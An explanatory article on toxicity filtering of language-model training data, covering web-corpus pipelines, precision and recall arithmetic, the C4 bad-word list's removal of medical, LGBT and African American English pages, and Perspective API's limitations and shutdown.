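# Toxicity filtering of AI training data: error rates, differing practices and disputed definitions

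## How web text becomes training data, and where a toxicity filter can go wrong

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. Most of the text in a typical corpus comes from the web, which contains a good deal of pornography, abuse and hate speech, so developers usually remove some material before training starts. A toxicity filter is any rule or program that removes text judged offensive, sexual, hateful or harmful.

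People disagree about what counts as toxic. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, repeat a common definition: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition works well for comment sections but hardly covers pornography, which many filters also target. Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, which describes a corpus from the nonprofit institute Ai2, concede that toxicity has no single definition.

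### The route of one page

Most large text corpora start from the public web archive that Common Crawl, a nonprofit, adds to every month. Its crawl for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages. Suppose one of them is a parenting forum thread with thirty posts about breastfeeding and one reply in which a user abuses another.

Developers often check a page's address first. For *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, the AI company Hugging Face used a list of blocked addresses to drop adult sites before extracting the text. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, Ai2 removes a page if its address contains a banned word or word fragment. Both methods in effect filter by site, without examining the writing on it. Soldaini and colleagues similarly excluded 26,123 Reddit forums that were banned or marked as sexual. The parenting thread gets through unless its address contains a banned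 string.

Next, software extracts the text and discards menus and page code. A classifier then identifies the language. Classifiers are models trained on labeled examples to score how well new text fits a category, and the developer sets a threshold, the minimum score for a document to count as part of that category. Hugging Face set the threshold for English at 0.65, which about 40% of documents met. Simple rules then filter documents by length, symbols and repetition. These rules don't measure toxicity, but they remove far more documents than any toxicity filter. In Ai2's run, the length rules alone removed 40% of all documents, compared with 0.9% for the address list. They would probably also remove a page containing only a one-line insult, because it is short.

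A word-list filter removes text that contains terms from a fixed list. Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) used two such lists to filter *mOSCAR*, a corpus of web pages with their images. The first was an English pattern for adult content, and a single match removed the whole page. The second listed toxic words in each language and removed a page only if it contained two distinct words from the list, because some words, such as their example "breast", are harmless in context. The forum thread uses "breast" in nearly every post, which is not enough to remove it, but the abusive reply contains a second listed word, so the filter removes all thirty posts.

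Toxicity classifiers can partly account for the words around a term. Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on a public set of online comments that human raters had labeled for Jigsaw, a Google unit. They scored each sentence separately and deleted only those above the threshold, which would remove the insult from the thread and keep the advice. A classifier may also be a language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which fine-tuned Qwen models score every document for safety, factual accuracy, grammar and several other qualities.

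Filters can also work on single tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) either left unwanted tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. They targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained on token-filtered text retained more biology knowledge than models trained on document-filtered text. This result may not carry over to insults, but document filters have to discard a whole page to remove a short passage, which should be a disadvantage for any category that appears in short passages on otherwise acceptable pages.

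Some filters affect how much toxic text remains even though they don't label toxicity. A quality filter keeps documents that resemble a chosen reference. Many pipelines used Wikipedia as the reference; Ai2 now uses, among other things, chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language explanations. Angry forum posts resemble none of these, so a quality filter is likely to remove them. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues studied how quality filters unintentionally shift the mix of topics in a corpus. Deduplication, which removes repeated text whether or not it is abusive, cut Ai2's collection from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents.

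In the last step, mixing, the developer sorts the remaining documents into groups and decides how often to draw on each. Ai2 sorts by 24 topics, one of which is "Adult Content", and by 20 grades of quality. A group with a weight near zero is effectively removed. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in Ai2's finished pool, only 3.15 billion contributed to the main training mix. *Olmo 3* describes no toxicity classifier among the steps for web text, so any abuse removed after the address check was a by-product of other choices.

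### Why cheap methods win

Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents. Its rule-based stage took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost roughly $11,300, or less than five cents per million documents. The address check used under 2% of that time.

A neural classifier that needs a hundredth of a second per page would take 80 years to get through the same collection on one machine. After deduplication it would take three years, or a little over a day on a thousand machines. Developers therefore tend to run crude rules first and save more accurate models for the pages that remain. They also train small, fast models to imitate large, slow ones. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model label pages by topic and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. Ai2 then replaced those classifiers with an even simpler kind for speed. For personal data such as phone numbers, Soldaini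 and colleagues judged model-based detectors impractical at their scale and used text patterns instead, losing some accuracy.

Address lists and word lists miss context, because the first are matched only against a page's address and the second only against individual words. Methods that could tell a breastfeeding forum from a pornographic one are the most expensive for a developer to run on the whole dataset.

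### A current pipeline without a toxicity step

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, used its Datakit pipeline to prepare data for a recent large run. Datakit started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents. Another step removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that the model could not memorize test answers. Datakit then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. To decide how heavily to weight each group, the team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weights.

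Held's summary of the pipeline lists no toxicity filter. Consistent with this, the scoring tools that Marin (2026) published in August produce a single quality score and a topic group, but no measure of toxicity.

Marin does not train on the raw web. Most of its tokens come from a few large organizations, including Ai2 and Hugging Face, which both block adult sites in the pipelines described above. Marin therefore probably inherits other people's filters, along with any errors in them. Its regression may also filter some text. If a group full of abuse does not improve benchmark scores, it will tend to get a small weight, without anyone deciding that abuse is unwanted.

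### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable page that the filter removes, and a false negative is a toxic page that it lets through. Recall is the share of toxic pages that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed pages that are toxic. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable pages that the filter removes. Readers easily mistake a low false positive rate for high precision.

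If 3% of 1,000,000 pages are toxic, a filter with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% will catch 24,000 of the 30,000 toxic pages and miss 6,000. It will also wrongly remove 2% of the 970,000 acceptable pages, or 19,400. That makes 43,400 pages removed in total. About 55% of them are toxic, which is the filter's precision, and the other 45% are acceptable.

If only 0.3% of the pages are toxic, the same filter catches 2,400 toxic pages. There are now slightly more acceptable pages, and it removes 19,940 of them, so its precision drops to 11%.

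| | 3% toxic | 0.3% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages removed | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| Toxic pages missed | 6,000 | 600 |
| Acceptable pages removed | 19,400 | 19,940 |
| Precision | 55% | 11% |
| Cohen's kappa, filter against true labels | 0.64 | 0.19 |

In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a toxic share *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term dominates the denominator. To get back to 55% at the lower prevalence, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of the earlier rate.

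Raw agreement is a poor guide when one category is rare. In the 3% case, the filter classifies 97.5% of pages correctly, but a filter that removed nothing would classify 97% correctly. The last row of the table therefore gives Cohen's kappa, which takes the observed agreement between two raters or systems, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each applies the label "toxic", and divides by the largest value this difference could have. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa also falls as toxic text becomes rarer, as the table shows, so kappas from corpora with very different proportions of toxic text are not directly comparable.

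Developers can move the threshold, which normally improves either recall or precision and worsens the other. With a sentence-level threshold of 0.4, Soldaini and colleagues' classifiers removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content. With a threshold of 0.0004, they removed 29.1% to 34.9%.

Published checks of real filters are small. Futeral and colleagues read 1,000 English and 1,000 French pages that their toxic-word list had removed, and report that 568 had toxic content. Precision, the share of removed pages that were toxic, was 28% if 568 is the total for both samples, or 57% if it is the figure per thousand. Either way, the list removed many acceptable pages.

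Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search the pages the filter kept, few of which are toxic. The same team looked at 1,000 images that had passed their image filters and found nothing sexual or otherwise unsafe. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would be more than three million images in a corpus of 1.15 billion.

Estimates of how much web text is toxic usually come from another filter. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports two measurements of C4, a web corpus already filtered with a word list. The paper's lexicon of offensive terms flagged 0.01% of documents, and its classifier flagged 5.75%. Some of that gap must be abuse that contains no listed word. Some may be error, because the classifier scored each sentence separately and a single hit marked the whole document. If such a classifier wrongly flags one harmless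 sentence in a thousand, it will flag about 5% of harmless fifty-sentence pages.

All of these measures assume that the "true" label, which somebody had to supply, is correct. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), NVIDIA researchers trained a toxicity classifier on 320,000 of Jigsaw's labeled examples, then tested how closely its scores matched those of Perspective API, Google's service for rating comments. A high score on that test means that the two systems give similar scores. It doesn't measure whether the people who wrote the pages, or readers in another country, would agree with either system, and a better classifier would not settle that question.

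The figures also don't show which errors matter more. In the 3% example, the filter removes 24,000 toxic pages and 19,400 acceptable ones, which is worthwhile if leaving in a toxic page does at least 0.8 times as much damage as losing an acceptable one. At 0.3%, it has to do more than eight times as much damage. Futeral and colleagues openly chose recall over precision and accepted that they might lose text from communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. Soldaini and colleagues instead kept the permissive threshold, even though small models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better in their tests. They kept it because the strict setting would have left them short of tokens, a reason that had little to do with harm.

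## The C4 word list

Much of what researchers know about word lists comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built to train the language model T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from the pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose. They also deleted repeated passages and any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. Finally, they dropped every page containing any term from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise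 Bad Words". About 750 GB of text remained.

The team said they removed offensive language because it was unlikely to help with any of their tasks, and they gave the same reason for removing placeholder text and source code. To test the rules, they trained the same model on an uncleaned version of the corpus. That version of the model scored lower on all seven benchmarks, for example 68.0 instead of 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. However, the uncleaned corpus was made without any of the rules except the language check, so the word list may not have contributed to the improvement.

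### A list made for search suggestions

Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, published the list on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2012. According to the introduction to the *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company used it to keep certain words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. It chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" Shutterstock conceded that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and invited the public to add words. The collection grew to 28 lists in various languages.

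This test is sensible for autocomplete because mistakes do little harm. Someone looking for pictures of baby bottles can still type "nipple" if the search box doesn't suggest it. In C4, the same entry deletes whole pages, so they are missing for anyone who trains a model on the corpus.

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022 about how the team came to use the list. The team wanted to make its corpus public, so Google's lawyers restricted it to public resources, which ruled out Google's own crawl of the web. Google also would not let the team publish its own exclusion list. None of the nine engineers working on T5 was responsible for the dataset, and none felt able to lead an effort to define harmful web content. The team instead borrowed a public list, which the creator called "the best bad option" available. This in effect left Shutterstock's staff and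 volunteers, who had written the list for a different purpose, to decide what T5 should learn from.

### Two sentences under the rule

The code that once accompanied Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* processes each page line by line. It first discards lines that are too short or lack end punctuation, then searches the remaining lines for listed terms with a non-letter, such as a space or comma, on each side. If it finds one, it drops the whole page.

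One public copy of the English list, *swearWords.json*, has 341 entries. Orr says the list has more than 400, so Google probably used a longer version.

Suppose a page of advice for new mothers contains the sentence "If the baby latches badly, the nipple may become sore and cracked." The line is long enough and ends in a period, so the program keeps it and searches it. "Nipple" is on the list and has a space on each side, so the program drops the whole page, including its advice on feeding times and weight gain. The same kind of false positive removes a page about bowel cancer that mentions the rectum.

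Suppose a page in a political forum contains the sentence "Immigrants are vermin, and decent people should drive them out of this town." None of these words is on the list. If no other line contains a match, the page stays in the corpus as a false negative. The filter can therefore miss contemptuous pages that contain no swear words, while removing pages by midwives, who can hardly avoid naming body parts.

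Many other entries have innocent meanings. "Scat" is a style of jazz singing, a "hooker" is a position in rugby, a "tit" is a songbird, and "how to kill" appears in advice about weeds. The filter treats hyphens as non-letters, so "same-sex marriage" matches "sex", and the filter removes a news report on marriage law that contains the phrase.

The exact matching also misses "swastikas", because only the singular is on the list. This version of the code also misses a listed word at the start of a line, because the search pattern requires a character before it. Gaps like these may explain why the Washington Post, in a count that Orr cites, found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4.

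### What the list removed

Google's lawyers did not allow the team to release C4, so the team released the code for rebuilding it, which cost thousands of dollars to run. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 in three versions for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. That April, Ai2 (2021) put the version built without the word list online. The last two rows below differ only in whether the list was used.

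| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every rule | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million pages by these rounded figures, or 28.6 million by the more exact counts on Hugging Face's dataset card. Both numbers are between 7% and 8% of the pages that had passed the other rules.

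The removed pages held 42 billion tokens, or 21% of the text. They averaged at least 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. One match is enough to remove a page, so the list tends to remove long pages, whatever they are about. If a listed term appears innocently once in every 10,000 words on average, about 4% of 400-word pages will contain one, compared with 33% of 4,000-word pages.

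Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by their distinctive words. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The 31% is only a rough estimate of the list's precision. A "largely sexual" group may include sex education, and some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch. If precision was about 31%, the list removed roughly two acceptable pages for every unwanted one. By the reasoning of the previous section, filtering with it would be worthwhile only if keeping an unwanted page did more than twice as much damage as losing an acceptable one.

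The team also checked which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. They searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ].

The value is zero if the filter removes pages with the term at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest values, much higher than terms for race and ethnicity. None of these five words is an entry by itself in the 341-entry copy of the list, so the pages must have contained something else on the list. The match on "same-sex" is probably part of the reason, since several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

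Pornography is another part of the explanation, because it uses some of the same words as labels. When the team read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages in this small sample were therefore the kind of material the list was meant to remove. Even so, these error rates are high, and they affect a subject that a model might well need to know about.

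### Removal by dialect

The audit found that the list removed 42% of pages that the team classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. In the final corpus, 97.8% of pages were classed as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

Dodge and colleagues did not know who had written the pages, so they inferred dialect with a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues had collected 59.2 million tweets with location data. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 inhabitants, and then averaged these shares for each user. The model learned from these averages which words go with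 which group, on the assumption that people's language roughly reflects the makeup of the places they tweet from. It estimates how much of a new text's wording fits each group, and Dodge and colleagues assigned every page to the group with the highest probability.

Blodgett and colleagues describe the census figures as a rough proxy for dialect, since not all African Americans speak African American English and some of its speakers are not African American. They were also unsure what the model had learned about Hispanic and Asian language. The "Asian" category included foreign languages, among them Spanish, and correlated only weakly with where Asian Americans live. They restricted their own analysis to the other two categories, so the 32% figure for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the 42% figure for African American English.

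The 42% figure also has problems. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same model and counted 447,032 African American English pages in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to check a sample of the labels. The raters found features of the dialect in 45% of texts where the model was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

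Profanity may also distort the comparison. The words that Blodgett and colleagues' model associates most strongly with Black neighborhoods include respelled swear words. If ordinary swear words also make the model more likely to assign a page to the associated dialect, the same word can affect both the page's label and its removal, which would exaggerate the gap.

As a check that depends less on vocabulary, Deas and colleagues ran a separate detector for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving". All 17 were less common with the word list than without it, and the omission of "is" or "are", as in "He running", was much rarer. The list probably removes more genuine African American English than White-aligned English, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more.

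The word list is also far from the main reason this dialect is scarce in C4. Even without the list, the model assigns only 0.11% of pages to the dialect. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share is 0.0009%, about a hundredth of that.

### Should developers use word lists?

The best argument for word lists is that they are easy to inspect and cheap, since they need no labeled examples or specialized hardware. Zhou, in *Negative words can be harmful*, considers them fundamentally flawed because toxicity depends on context, but still counts convenience and ease of scaling as real advantages for corpora of trillions of tokens. Anyone with the list and the code can reproduce the filter's decisions and find the exact word that got a page removed. That openness let Dodge and colleagues audit the filter by switching off one rule and examining the difference, which they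 could not have done with a proprietary classifier.

The list also partly worked. If the sexual groups in the sample are representative, it removed about nine million largely sexual pages with almost no downside. Among African American English texts, Deas and colleagues' raters found more inappropriate and stereotyped ones in the version without the list. But they also judged 29% of the African American English texts in the filtered version inappropriate for a model to produce. Many of these contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks. The raters agreed only slightly on what was inappropriate (kappa 0.19), so the 29% figure is uncertain.

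Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists. They argue that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it, as when Black speakers reclaim a slur, and that people can express hatred through innuendo. They also expect models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the removed pages.

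Some of the damage came from how Google applied the list and would be easy to repair. Deleting the anatomical terms would save many medical pages, and requiring more than one match would protect long documents. Neither change would catch the sentence about immigrants, and adding "vermin" to the list would remove pages about pest control. Telling such a sentence from a page about pest control requires a classifier that considers the whole sentence. But classifiers are not necessarily fairer. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English.

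### The list after C4

Through C4, the list also affected models other than T5. Google trained its Switch Transformer on the corpus, and Orr reports that C4 made up 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, a later Google language model. Some later corpora include C4 and so inherit its omissions, whatever filters their developers choose. The list also affected T5's vocabulary. T5's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, was trained on English pages without the listed words, so it splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

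Other developers kept the method but changed the details, as Futeral and colleagues did with the two-word rule in *mOSCAR*. Zhou calls the Shutterstock list outdated and proposes a replacement, ToxicTrig. Another successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, merges many older lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers ask native speakers to review the entries. Under C4's one-match rule, a list that long could remove far more harmless text than the original did.

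Several recent pipelines no longer match words in a page's text. *Dolma* (2024) relies on classifiers, *FineWeb2* and *Olmo 3* (both 2025) check web addresses, and Held's 2026 summary of Marin's pipeline lists no toxicity filter. An address check would normally let through both the advice about breastfeeding and the sentence about immigrants.

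## Perspective API as a corpus filter

For most of the past decade, researchers who wanted a classifier instead of a word list usually turned to Perspective API, a free online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A program sends it text and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments, and Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day.

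Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses the common definition of toxicity from the first section, rude language likely to make someone leave a discussion. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces this idea to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. But most documents in a corpus are not part of a conversation, and it is unclear what it would mean for a novel or a court judgment to make someone leave one.

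### Labels and scores

Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer version of the classifier that used 38 million labeled records from the service's own traffic, most of them in English.

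The instructions to raters were looser than Perspective API's public definition of toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while raters could call it toxic if it met either condition. A crude joke among friends that bothers nobody is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

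The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, so a page that scores 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.6. It is also not quite the probability that a page in a corpus is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score *s* is correct for such a dataset, then in a corpus with a toxic share *p* the probability is

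*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 3%, a page that scores 0.5 has a 3% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 22% probability. A page needs a score of 0.97 to be as likely toxic as not. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that web pages otherwise resemble the comments in Jigsaw's dataset, but a threshold of 0.5 clearly does not mean "more likely toxic than not".

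### Short comments and long pages

Web pages differ from comments most obviously in length. Lees and colleagues pretrained their classifier on sequences of at most 512 bytes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. The average page that stayed in C4 has about 430 tokens, or roughly 1,700 characters, so about 70% of it would go unscored. The score for the parenting thread from the first section would depend on the first few posts, and an abusive reply further down would have no effect. Earlier versions may not have had this limit, so it is hard to tell which older studies it affected.

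Developers can split documents before scoring them. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a corpus divided into samples of 2,000 tokens, because a whole document's score may be wrong for some of its parts. Of these samples, 4.14% scored above 0.5. But 2,000 tokens is about 8,000 characters, still sixteen times the 500-character limit.

Smaller pieces also require more requests, and the service was never built to process whole corpora. It took about a tenth of a second to respond, ten times as long as the classifier in the first section's 80-year example. Jigsaw also capped the number of requests per user. NVIDIA's researchers said they trained the substitute classifier described in *Data, Data Everywhere* because of these caps.

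### How Perspective became the standard

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective in *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure toxicity in both training data and models. They scored the roughly eight million documents in WebText, the corpus of pages linked from Reddit that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About 340,000 documents (4.3%) scored 0.5 or more, although OpenAI had excluded pages linked from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. The figure was 2.1% in OpenWebText, an open replica of the corpus.

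The team then built a test for language models from 100,000 sentences in the replica, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half, had models generate 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Even among first halves with low scores, 48% led GPT-2 to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

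To check the scores, three of the researchers read 100 web documents and 100 outputs from GPT-2. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's for 88% of the documents but 80% of the outputs, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but a drop is plausible because Jigsaw trained the classifier on people's comments, not text from language models. Cutting the text after 20 tokens may also cause errors. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) notes that the cut can fall inside a harmless word and leave "ass" at the end.

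Many researchers adopted the method. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

They attribute Perspective's popularity partly to its price, its speed and Google's reputation. Once well-known benchmarks used Perspective, researchers also needed it to compare their results with earlier ones, whether or not it was the best classifier.

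### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind removed C4 documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The 0.05 threshold left only 22% of the corpus. They trained models on the filtered text and used Perspective again to score the models' outputs. They explain in a footnote that they chose Perspective as the filter over a classifier of their own because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

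The same team took more care with a different method, which rejects toxic outputs from a finished model, by using a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the outputs. However, they trained this classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had labeled for toxicity, so the classifier probably shared some of Perspective's errors.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how such errors can escape notice. Perspective tends to score reclaimed slurs too high and hatred without explicit abuse too low, so as a filter it will remove friendly posts that contain such slurs and keep politely worded contemptuous ones. A model trained on the remaining text will write fewer slurs but as much contempt as before. Perspective will then give the model a lower toxicity score because slurs are rarer and the contempt still scores too low. Some of the improvement may be real, but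 testing with Perspective cannot reveal mistakes that Perspective also made as a filter.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered corpora with Perspective at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. They warn that "toxic" in their paper means only that a document triggered the classifier. They also used Perspective to grade their models' outputs, but they tested how well the models recognized toxicity on datasets that other researchers had labeled. In the Pile, one of their corpora, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source but also contained high-quality text, so a threshold meant for comment sections could remove a good deal of literature.

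Human ratings avoid this circularity. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate their models' outputs, and the average human rating fell along with Perspective's, so the methods did reduce toxicity. After the strongest interventions, though, raters often disagreed with Perspective's high scores. This is expected from the formula for precision in the first section, because such outputs contain little toxic text. Perspective is therefore least reliable for comparing models whose toxicity has fallen the most.

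### Errors on web pages

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested Perspective on 491 web pages that two experts at Microsoft had labeled. The researchers split each page into 500-character chunks, gave the page the score of its highest-scoring chunk, and counted it as toxic at a threshold of 0.4, which had worked best on a separate set of examples. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.51, so Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages.

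Perspective missed toxic text partly because about half of the test's toxic labels were for harmful ideology and misinformation, illegal activities or self-harm, which Jigsaw had not designed the classifier to detect. But Perspective also had a recall of only 0.55 on a set of single sentences about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Those sentences needed no chunking, so page length is probably not the main cause of the misses.

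The precision of 0.80 would be lower in a real corpus, because toxic pages are much rarer there. About a third of the test pages were toxic, assuming the experts put no page under two harms. A precision of 0.80 then implies that Perspective wrongly flagged 6.6% of the acceptable pages. With the same error rates, its precision in a corpus with 3% toxic pages would be 0.19.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Mendu and colleagues deliberately included many acceptable pages that are hard to classify, such as news reports on violence and advice on sexual health. They estimate that such pages make up 3.4% to 10.6% of web corpora. If all the false positives came from these pages, and they made up 7% of the corpus, precision would be just under 70%. The test does not show where between 19% and 70% the true figure lies.

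Some of Perspective's errors affect particular groups. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because identity terms appear more often in abusive comments than in others. Jigsaw, which published this failure itself, compiled a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. Rieder and Skop found that this worked well for the chosen terms, which leaves the question of who chooses them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, later studies still found that Perspective flagged too much LGBT content and African American English. Replacing C4's word list with Perspective would therefore not have solved the problem that Dodge and colleagues found. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

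Jigsaw advised against moderating comments without human review because its models would always make some mistakes. A corpus filter removes millions of pages without such review.

### German scores higher than English

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) collected about 1.2 million German tweets on COVID-19 vaccines and scored them in the original and in English machine translation. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

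Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets, to check whether machine translation had softened the insults. The tweets' scores hardly changed after translation into English but rose after translation into German. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although few people would call such text rude. More than 10% of tweets from German-speaking countries received one of a handful of exact scores, which suggests a fault in the classifier. The researchers found no words or characters that explained this, and they could not inspect the model.

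One threshold can therefore have very different effects across the languages in a multilingual corpus. The threshold of 0.1 that Welbl and colleagues used for English would remove more than half of these German tweets. Perspective can also score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Unannounced retraining

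Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time and did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* data in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,200.

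They also rescored outputs in HELM, a public benchmark of 37 language models that had been running for only about six months. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place for the share of toxic outputs, although its outputs had not changed.

The newer scores may well be more accurate, but researchers compared them with old scores as if both came from the same version of Perspective. The 4.3% for GPT-2's training data also comes from the 2020 version, and a later version would probably give a lower figure. Welbl and colleagues found in 2021 that 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more. Much of the difference between the two percentages may be due to the word list used to filter C4, but some of it could come from changes in Perspective.

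### The shutdown

Perspective API's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and a shift in its own mission to other challenges. Jigsaw offers no help with migration, but many developers can now ask a general language model to label text instead.

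Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all their texts whenever they compare a new method with an old one. From January 2027, nobody will be able to do this. Researchers will also be unable to repeat a filtering experiment from the raw corpus unless the original team saved its scores or a list of the documents it removed.

Hartmann and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in April 2026, have archived some of Perspective's scores. Between May and August they scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, and published the results. Perspective gives no version number, so they recorded the time of each request instead. The archive will help researchers compare a new classifier with the final version of Perspective. But it covers mainly benchmarks and collections of comments, and is much smaller than a corpus such as C4, which has 365 million pages.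 Researchers also can't use it to find out how earlier versions would have scored a text.

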